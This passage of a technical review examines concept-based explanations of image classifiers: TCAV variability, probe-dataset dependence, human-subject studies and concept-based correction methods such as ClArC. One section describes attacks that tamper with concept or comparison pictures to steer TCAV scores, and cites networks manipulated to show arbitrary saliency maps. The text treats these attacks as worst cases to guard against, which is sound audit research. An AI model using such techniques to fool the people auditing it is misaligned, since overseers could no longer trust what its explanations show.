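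*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations after all, but it also relies on comparing explanations from spurious and clean networks. Someone auditing a single network has no clean version to compare it with, so a measurable difference between the two kinds of network wouldn't by itself alert them to a spurious correlation.

ACE should be better suited to finding unsuspected faults because it needs no concepts chosen in advance. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur. The 25% figure may understate ACE's ability to find the tag, since ACE looks for groups of similar segments across many pictures, and a quarter of 50 pictures might be enough to form a group. The basketball jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found were an unsuspected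 feature, but they were compact and easy to cut out, unlike a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. Only some had been warned about possible spurious signals. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

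| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants with TCAV scores rated the spurious network below the midpoint, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only with a warning. But the median ratings of the two networks differed by one point with both TCAV and SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned. The warning therefore seems to have made participants with TCAV scores more suspicious of both networks without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, but these give little reason to prefer concepts to pixels, and they suggest that both kinds of explanation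 helped a little even without a warning.

### The same network, explained with other pictures

A concept explanation also depends on the probe dataset, the labelled pictures used to find the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two probe datasets to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103.

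First, a simple model was fitted to predict the network's output from the concepts labelled in each picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. Part of this difference may come from the lists of labels, because an explanation can't include an ice rink if the dataset has no label for it.

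That excuse doesn't apply to the concept vectors, which Ramaswamy and colleagues compared for 32 concepts found in both datasets. The vectors detected their concepts well. On average, a picture with the concept outscored one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. In a layer with 512 activations, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.04 away from zero, so the vectors had very little in common.

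The two vectors may both be good detectors, since many different directions can separate the same two sets of pictures. But with two nearly perpendicular vectors, TCAV can easily produce opposite results about what the network uses. The similarity is also far below the 0.62 that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found within a single collection, even though they derived their second set of directions from pictures without the objects.

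Network Dissection, which names single units, did somewhat better. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with both datasets, and 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but note that few datasets have concept labels. Plain saliency maps don't depend on a probe dataset because they need no labelled examples, although Integrated Gradients depends similarly on its baseline.

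### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation such as "it's a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network detects the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it, and adjusted the scores to what they would be if every concept were as rare as a class.

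| Dataset | Median score, concepts | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They also examined ten randomly chosen scene classes and the five most important concepts in an existing method's explanation of each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

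The very low scores partly reflect the adjustment for rarity. Suppose a classifier is right on 91% of pictures with a concept and 91% of those without it. If only one picture in 200 has the concept, about 95% of the classifier's detections are false. The same adjustment applies to the classes, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison. But the comparison favours the classes because their scores come from networks trained throughout to recognise them, while the concepts get only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. A concept that is hard to read from the final activations could also be easy to detect at an earlier layer.

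The finding is therefore a reason to doubt particular explanations, and "screen door" deserves more doubt than "toilet" as an explanation for "bathroom". But the finding doesn't show which concepts the network uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat ease of learning as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### Scores that change from run to run

Even when the concept pictures are fixed, TCAV scores depend on the random pictures they are contrasted with. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run, indicating a positive influence, and 0.5 in another, indicating none. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, and confirm this on images, text, tables and combined data.

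The TCAV score may keep varying even when the concept vector has stabilised, because it counts only the signs of the dot products $S(x)$. If a concept has no effect on the class score for a picture, $S(x)$ fluctuates around zero. More random pictures make the fluctuations smaller, but the sign is still about equally likely to be positive or negative. Wenkmann and Garreau find that averaging over separate runs reduces the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

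Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the hard count with a gradual one. In the version they recommend for measuring confidence, the score for $m$ pictures is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of $S(x_i)$ across possible samples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose $\tau_i$ is 0.05 and $S(x_i)$ is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next. The picture's contribution then drops from 1 to 0 in ordinary TCAV, but only from 0.58 to 0.42 in the new score.

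Each picture's value is meant to be the probability that the concept's effect on it is positive, but it does not measure the size of the effect. With enough examples, $\tau_i$ becomes tiny and a negligible positive effect scores close to 1. If a concept has exactly no effect, the value for a picture is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples there are. Its variance is then a third of ordinary TCAV's, but the value is still unstable. Another setting of the curve, using one vector fitted to all the examples, matches the average of several TCAV runs with about a third less variance.

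In experiments with ten CUB attributes and ten species, smoothing made the scores less variable and left the ranking of concepts almost unchanged. The choice of comparison pictures mattered more. Schnoor and colleagues computed one reference direction by comparing all birds with and without an attribute, and another by making the comparison within each species, to better separate the attribute from the species that have it. The two directions often gave considerably different counts of the pictures that an attribute affected positively. Smoothing can't correct this because it reduces only the noise around a direction and doesn't change the direction itself.

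Computing a plain gradient map involves no random sampling, so the same network and picture always produce the same map. But a slight change to the picture can change a saliency map a great deal.

### Choosing the examples to get the answer

Someone who wants a particular TCAV score can exploit this dependence on examples. One common way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average activation of the comparison pictures from that of the concept pictures. If the concept average is (2, 1) and the comparison average is (1, 0), the vector is (1, 1). If we keep the same network and concept pictures but choose comparison pictures whose average is (3, 0), the vector becomes (−1, 1). For a class whose gradient is always (1, 0), this change lowers the TCAV score from 1 to 0.

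Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of comparison pictures is rather arbitrary, and they describe an attack on TCAV. The attacker decides for each class whether the score should go up or down, then searches for a vector that gives as many pictures as possible the desired sign for their class. On a small image network, the attack shifted the scores of three classes. They present it as a worst case, and the demonstration doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

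An attacker can also tamper with the concept pictures. The attack in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) changes each colour value in them by at most 8 out of 255. Turning a concept vector back into a picture may not reveal the tampering, since in small experiments the pictures from attacked and clean vectors looked much alike. The risk is most obvious in an audit where the network's developer also supplies the examples.

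Attacks on saliency maps usually need access to the picture being explained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, cites work in which small changes to a picture altered its saliency map but not the model's prediction. An auditor who takes new photographs is safer from this attack, but may still be using concept examples that someone else supplied and could have altered.

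Kim and colleagues suggest that concept scores could help detect adversarial attacks. They altered pictures so that a network wrongly classified them as zebras, and the TCAV scores for these pictures had a different distribution from those for real zebras. Their test was small, and the attack wasn't also designed to fool TCAV.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks with random weights. Concept methods, like saliency maps, can produce plausible explanations of these networks. Sparse autoencoders find units in them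 that seem interpretable, and linear classifiers of the kind that produce concept vectors can read information from their activations with surprising accuracy.

The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits and there are $B$ copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T \text{ at least as high as the real network's}\}}{B + 1}$$

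Suppose a linear classifier detects "striped" with 85% accuracy in the trained network, and 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well. Then $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them reaches 85%.

The paper tries this on language models, with a linear classifier or regression at each layer:

- For positive and negative film reviews, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies.
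- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies.
- For the latitude and longitude of place names, the researchers randomised everything except the first layer, which turns words into numbers. That layer alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's final layers still did clearly better than the randomised ones.

Failing the test doesn't mean the information is absent. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a classifier can often still recover what the words contained. Image networks presumably behave the same way with simple concepts. A "red" vector could do well in an untrained network because the colour is in the picture.

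This control complements the one Kim and colleagues built into TCAV, which keeps the network and randomises the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists controls that take less computation or are narrower. Shuffling the concept labels shows how well a classifier does by chance, while randomising a single block of layers shows whether that block contributed anything. The paper recommends reporting an explanation's uncertainty and, where several explanations fit equally well, reporting all of them.

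Passing the test shows that training made a concept easier to detect. Like a high region score, it doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

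## Experiments in which people read concept explanations

A faithful explanation can still fail to help the person who reads it, and only a test with people can show whether it helps. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about a fifth of evaluations involve human subjects. Its review of 97 papers with user studies found that explanations improve people's ratings of how well they understand a model, but the results are mixed when researchers test that understanding.

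### What participants have to do

The experiments set four kinds of task:

- **Finding a bias.** Participants say which features a model relies on. This is closest to what someone needs to know before correcting a model, but researchers can only mark the answers if they know the model's biases.
- **Predicting the output.** Participants say what the model will output for a new image. They can succeed with a rule they couldn't put into words.
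- **Telling right predictions from wrong ones.** A participant who knows birds can do this without knowing anything about the network.
- **Stating a preference.** Participants say which explanation they like or would want to use.

Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly points out that most experiments with deliberately wrong explanations measured how accurate the person and the AI were together, which can change with people's trust in the model even if their understanding of it stays the same.

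An easier test measures only whether people can recognise a concept. Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers five image crops, four from one CRAFT concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, while guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With the simpler concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, and in a survey in *FaCT* (2025), people rated 46 collections of images for how interpretable they looked. People have to recognise a concept before they can learn anything from it, but a network might not use a concept that people recognise easily.

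### Looking for a known bias

Sixt and colleagues invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky holds one pair of legs inwards and Stretchy holds it outwards. When the legs are near the middle, the two animals are equally likely. In those pictures Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue, so a network gains accuracy by using colour. Peekies with legs clearly inwards have mostly cubic blocks, and Stretchies with legs clearly outwards have mostly round ones. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the label.

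The researchers changed one attribute at a time to find out what their trained network used. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the animal's colour 7.1% and changing the blocks' shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant. They also counted posture as irrelevant, although bending the animal flipped 3.6%, almost as many as changing the blocks' shape.

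Each participant saw 50 images in one of three arrangements:

- The baseline group saw pictures sorted into five columns by the network's output, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual group saw rows in which a single picture changed step by step, so that the network's output moved from one animal towards the other.
- The concept group saw five concepts, each as two rows of example pictures with a highlighted region. Sixt and colleagues had factorised the network's activations into ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the output. None had a name.

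Participants then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. They all had degrees and had passed tests on three tutorial videos they watched. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. Of the 240 who finished, Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 because of copied answers or serious misunderstandings, which left 192.

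Accuracy was 80.8% in the baseline group (71 people), 84.5% in the counterfactual group (62 people) and 32.2% in the concept group (59 people). The baseline and counterfactual groups didn't differ significantly. The exclusions removed 21 of the 80 people in the concept group and 9 of the 80 in the baseline group, which probably made the concepts look better than they were.

Converting the accuracy figures into the share of each group that called an attribute relevant shows what went wrong:

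| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 4% | 21% | 81% |
| Posture | No | 30% | 29% | 68% |

People in the concept group were more likely to choose the two irrelevant attributes than any of the three relevant ones.

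Sixt and colleagues had expected the concepts to do worse because an animal's colour, shape and posture occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted animal could stand for any of them. One participant wrote that the explanation "could be because of color, shape or rotation". The position of the legs relative to the spine is also hard to show by marking a region. The concepts were poor summaries of the network as well. Their correlations with its output ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so the best one accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

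These reasons explain why the concepts didn't help, but uninformative explanations should leave people near 50%. Something must have led participants to the wrong answers, and their comments don't make clear why so many chose the background. The concept group would still have ranked last if it had scored 68%, as far above 50% as its actual score was below.

The experiment is strong evidence against showing people unnamed regions and expecting them to work out the concept. It is much weaker evidence against named concepts, since a TCAV score for "blue" would at least have separated colour from shape. The experiment also didn't test saliency maps, which would have had the same difficulty with overlapping attributes, so it doesn't show that pixel-based explanations work better than concept-based ones.

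### Predicting what the network will output

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of saliency map on 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's output and an explanation, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without explanations. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions and did not depend on the network.

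Each of the three tasks used a different network. The first network sorted huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third was a standard image network that often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's outputs were wrong, so recognizing the animal didn't help people predict the output.

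Fel and colleagues later ran the same tests with ACE and CRAFT. Both papers report scores relative to the group without explanations. The table instead gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
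| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

The husky result is the best evidence that concept explanations help people understand a network. With full CRAFT explanations, which include maps of where each concept is in the picture, people predicted almost every output. Without the maps, CRAFT was only about two points ahead of Grad-CAM, so most of its advantage came from combining concepts with locations. On the leaves, CRAFT led SmoothGrad by about one point, which could easily be chance with around 30 people per group and 21 test images each.

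The comparison also wasn't randomised. Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for ACE and CRAFT, 22 to 32 per group, and took the figures for saliency maps and for no explanation from the earlier experiment. Any difference between the two sets of online workers would look like a difference between explanations. Such a difference probably couldn't explain all of a 12-point gap, but it could explain a gap of one or two points.

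None of the explanations helped people on the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail here because they show which parts of an image influence the model but not what it detects there. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. But the analysis covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. CRAFT was designed to supply the missing information, yet people who used it did worse on the fox task than people with no explanation. Either CRAFT found the wrong concepts, or the missing information isn't the main problem.

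An earlier experiment also found that saliency maps give people little help in predicting what an ordinary network will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new image. Those who had seen saliency maps for similar images were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who hadn't.

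Colin and colleagues also compared how useful the maps were to people with how well they did on the deletion test. Maps that did better were no more useful, and possibly slightly less so. Elisha and colleagues' improvements on the same kind of test are therefore weak evidence that adding concepts to a saliency map helps its readers.

### How many concepts people can use

A person can also apply a concept explanation by hand, checking which concepts are in a picture and adding up their weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online workers. Some saw explanations of four scene classes that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which of the concepts were in each picture. The researchers used these marks to calculate a class for each picture and compared it with the network's output. Other workers saw ten example images per class instead of explanations.

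| Explanation | Time per picture | Concepts recognised | Output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing among four classes gives 25%, so every group learned something. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the explanation gives the network's output when every concept is marked correctly, so someone who made no mistakes would have scored 100%. Errors in recognising concepts therefore lowered the scores of people given concept explanations by about 36 points, and they scored barely higher than people given example images, who took less time.

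Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how many of the network's predictions each explained correctly. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The recommendation to use at most 32 concepts comes mainly from these preferences, and Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that developers looking for faults might accept more complexity. Recognition was already getting worse between 8 and 16 concepts, and performance did not drop sharply at 32.

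Existing explanations use far more concepts. Network Dissection draws on 1,197, another method on 660 and the usual CUB bottleneck on 112. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking 112 concepts would take nearly three minutes per picture, and checking 1,197 would take about half an hour. The limit is on how many concepts people have to read at once, so a method can keep a large vocabulary if it shows only a few concepts for each prediction. But the explanation is incomplete if the hidden concepts still affect the output. Bottlenecks that use only about five concepts per prediction avoid this problem but are less accurate.

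### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They compared two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with the explanations from two networks that classify a picture by matching its parts to prototypes (small pieces of training photographs). A prototype resembles a concept because it recurs across images, but it has no name, and none of the studies used named concepts.

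In one task, people saw a prediction for a bird photograph with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. The last column covers only photographs the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked |
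|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. Grad-CAM was the best explanation for choosing among four species but among the worst for rejecting a single wrong prediction, so the task can change which explanation looks better. When the network was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

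The way the researchers presented the prototypes may have worsened the results. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how such networks classify an image. But people's judgments of what looks alike also differed from the networks' similarity ratings. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06.

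Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### What users of a bird app prefer

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Each user saw three real identifications, two of them wrong, with four mock-up explanations: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of weighted concepts and a set of prototypes.

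Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes among their favourites. Most also liked the concepts, because birders identify birds by their parts and teach each other that way. But some found the numbers in the concept explanations overwhelming, and others thought terms such as "white body" were too general and wanted birders' words, such as "wingbars". Participants disagreed about the heatmaps, and a common complaint was that they only highlighted the bird.

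The interviewers had no access to Merlin's networks, so the mock-ups didn't show how the app works. People can like a made-up explanation as much as a faithful one, so their reactions in these interviews don't show whether an explanation is faithful. The interviews are more useful as evidence of what people would do with explanations. Several participants with a technical background wanted to use them to send corrections to the developers. One, responding to an explanation made of parts, suggested giving pixel-level feedback by tapping a region that a prototype had matched by mistake and marking it "not a part of the bird".

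### Comparing concepts with saliency maps

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly comparing concept explanations with saliency maps. It turns a photograph into a line drawing that emphasises the concepts behind a prediction. In tests on facial expressions and skin lesions, people interpreted the drawings faster than saliency maps. But the method adjusts each drawing until it is similar, as measured by CLIP, to both the photograph and the predicted label. A drawing adjusted to look "surprised" will help people guess that the network predicted "surprised", whether or not it shows what the network used. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing explanations from their test phase. *SketchXplain*'s drawings also combine concepts with saliency maps, so the study doesn't compare one with the other.

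*When more precision is worse* (2026) tested whether people judge a network differently when a concept explanation suggests that it uses the background of a scene. This didn't seem to affect participants' judgments. If the result holds more widely, someone could read "water background" in an explanation of a bird classifier without seeing a fault. Knowing what a network uses is little help in correcting it unless the person also recognises that the network shouldn't be using that feature.

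Researchers have compared unnamed concepts with sorted images and counterfactuals, named concepts with example images, and prototypes with heatmaps. Fel and colleagues compared concepts with saliency maps, but used groups recruited for separate experiments. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby et al. (2025) gave some groups both concepts and saliency maps, but no group saw saliency maps alone. Adebayo and colleagues compared TCAV scores with saliency maps in a single experiment, but asked people only whether they would recommend the network. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see either named concepts or saliency maps for the same network and then tested whether they could identify its bias or predict its next output.

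## Methods for correcting a model from concept feedback, tested with simulated feedback

Someone who decides that a network shouldn't use the water still needs a way to change it. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) reports that most research that uses concepts to improve models tries to make them easier to interpret. Fewer methods try to make models work better on new data, and researchers usually compare these methods with pixel masks.

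### Penalising marked pixels

Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For image $n$, the mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ should not matter and 0 otherwise. If $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class $k$ and 0 for the others, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the loss is

$$\sum_n \sum_k -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

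The first term is small when the predictions are right, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term adds up the squared gradients at the marked pixels. If the gradient is 3 at a marked background pixel and 2 at an unmarked pixel on the bird, only the background pixel counts, and it adds $9\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues don't reward large gradients at relevant pixels, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its answer.

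They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. A network trained using the method, with masks marking the squares, reached about 96% in the test, as high as a network trained and tested on digits without squares. The program that placed the squares also supplied the masks.

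The penalty strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because researchers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out images, and these images usually contain the same spurious correlation if they come from the same source. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

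A better-looking explanation also doesn't prove that the network has been corrected. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) cites work in which researchers manipulated networks to produce arbitrary saliency maps while keeping the same predictions. Any correction that penalises an explanation therefore needs testing on images where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

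In practice, someone has to draw the masks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *Robustar*, a tool in which the user opens a training image and brushes out the spurious pixels. A second model can outline the background automatically, which they found saved a lot of work on everyday photographs but often much less on X-rays.

### Faults that a mask can't express

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, give an example in which each digit has its own colour in the training pictures, but this pairing doesn't hold in the test pictures. An ordinary network classifies 100% of the training pictures correctly, but only 23% of the test pictures. When it mistakes a zero for a nine, the saliency map highlights the zero, which is the correct region. A mask over those pixels would train the network to ignore the digit's shape as well as its colour.

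A fault can also cover the whole picture, as when one hospital's scanner produces brighter images. The mask is then 1 everywhere, so the penalty only shrinks gradients in general. In medical images, an artefact may lie on top of tissue that matters for the diagnosis. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, warn that masking the artefact could remove important information.

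### Penalising explanations over symbols

Stammer and colleagues wanted to let a person correct a network with instructions such as "never focus on the color". They built CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training set but can be any colour in the test set. The second class has a similar misleading pattern involving material, and the third has none.

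Their method works on a network with two parts:

1. The first part finds the objects in a scene and fills in a table of their size, shape, material, colour and position.
2. The second part predicts the class from the table.
3. Integrated Gradients, otherwise a pixel method, calculates how much each table entry contributed to the prediction.
4. A person states which entries should or shouldn't matter, for one scene, for a class or for the whole dataset.
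5. Further training penalises the difference between that statement and the explanation. Only the second part was corrected in this way, since Stammer and colleagues assumed that the first part already worked almost perfectly.

They compared this with mask feedback on an ordinary image network. The table shows test accuracy, including on a larger version of the dataset with seven classes.

| Network and feedback | Three classes | Seven classes |
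|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, none | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Symbolic network, none | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Symbolic network, concept feedback | 91.3% | 95.0% |

With three classes, concept feedback raised accuracy by nearly ten points, while masks barely improved it. Masks did slightly better with seven classes, raising accuracy by 4.8 points against 4.0 for concept feedback. The symbolic network was also more accurate before correction, so its higher final accuracy isn't all due to the feedback.

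The simulated teacher was very well informed. It gave the ordinary network exact outlines of the relevant objects and the symbolic network the true rule for each class, which is far more information than "ignore the colour". Anyone with both the table of objects and the true rules could write the classifier by hand, without training.

A single instruction never to use grey is closer to what a person might say. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to about 83%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 82% to about 83%. Because the classes have equal numbers of test images, the gain on the first class alone would have raised overall accuracy by ten points, so the other two classes must have lost about 13 points on average. The size of this loss is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs, but an instruction that improves accuracy on one class can evidently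 reduce it on others.

### Changing a network along a concept vector

Most networks have no table of symbols, but a concept vector can be used instead. Anders and colleagues call their family of methods ClArC, for Class Artifact Compensation. The "Clever Hans" in their title was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

They look for suspicious features by clustering saliency maps, so here a pixel explanation helps to find the fault and a concept vector is used to correct it. A person inspects the clusters and decides which features the network shouldn't use. Pictures with and without the feature then give a concept vector $v$ of length 1 at some layer. There are two original ways to use it and one later addition:

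- **P-ClArC** projects the concept out of the activations. If $z$ is a picture's activations and $\bar z$ the average for pictures without the feature, the network continues from

$$z' = z - \bigl(v \cdot (z - \bar z)\bigr)\,v$$

  This differs from the simple erasure described earlier only in that it sets the concept to its usual value in clean pictures, where erasure sets it to zero. The weights below and above the layer stay as they were, and no training is necessary.
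- **A-ClArC** does the reverse. It moves the activations of training pictures to the value typical of pictures *with* the feature, then continues training. Once every class seems to have a watermark, the watermark is no use for telling classes apart, and the weights adapt.
- **RR-ClArC**, from Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, carries the idea of Ross and colleagues' penalty over to concepts. If $\tilde f$ is the part of the network above the layer and $a(x)$ the activations, it adds to the loss

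$$\bigl(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

TCAV counts how often the quantity inside the brackets is positive. Training changes only the weights above the layer, because changing the others could move the concept's direction. The penalty can apply to a single class.

All of these methods need someone to label pictures as having or lacking the feature. The person gives instance-level feedback on a sample of the data, and the method turns it into a concept. Pahde and colleagues reduce the labelling by fitting a rough vector to a few examples and ranking the other pictures by how strongly they match it. A person checks the top-ranked pictures, and the corrected labels give a better vector.

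The direction of a concept vector depends heavily on how it is fitted. TCAV usually uses the normal to a classifier's boundary, which can point away from the concept's direction in order to cancel noise. Dreyer and colleagues instead correlate the activations with the labels, which for yes-or-no labels gives the direction from one group's average to the other's. They added known artefacts to pictures and measured the average change in one network's activations. The correlation vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with this change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifier vectors.

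They then tested the corrections on four faults. They brightened hand X-rays from one age group, hid a text message in the lowest-order bits of skin-lesion photographs, and stamped the time on photographs of tench. The fourth fault was already in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where people with visible collars are rarely blond. These are average accuracies over three networks, first on clean pictures and then on pictures with the feature:

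| Method | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.4 / 46.8 | 80.7 / 51.5 | 69.8 / 49.9 | 95.7 / 66.5 |
| Pixel masks | 77.2 / 49.1 | 79.5 / 57.5 | 69.6 / 55.9 | 94.9 / 80.5 |
| P-ClArC | 73.0 / 61.1 | 51.9 / 46.2 | 69.8 / 59.6 | 83.3 / 60.1 |
| A-ClArC | 76.9 / 60.2 | 76.7 / 62.4 | 68.0 / 64.7 | 95.3 / 71.3 |
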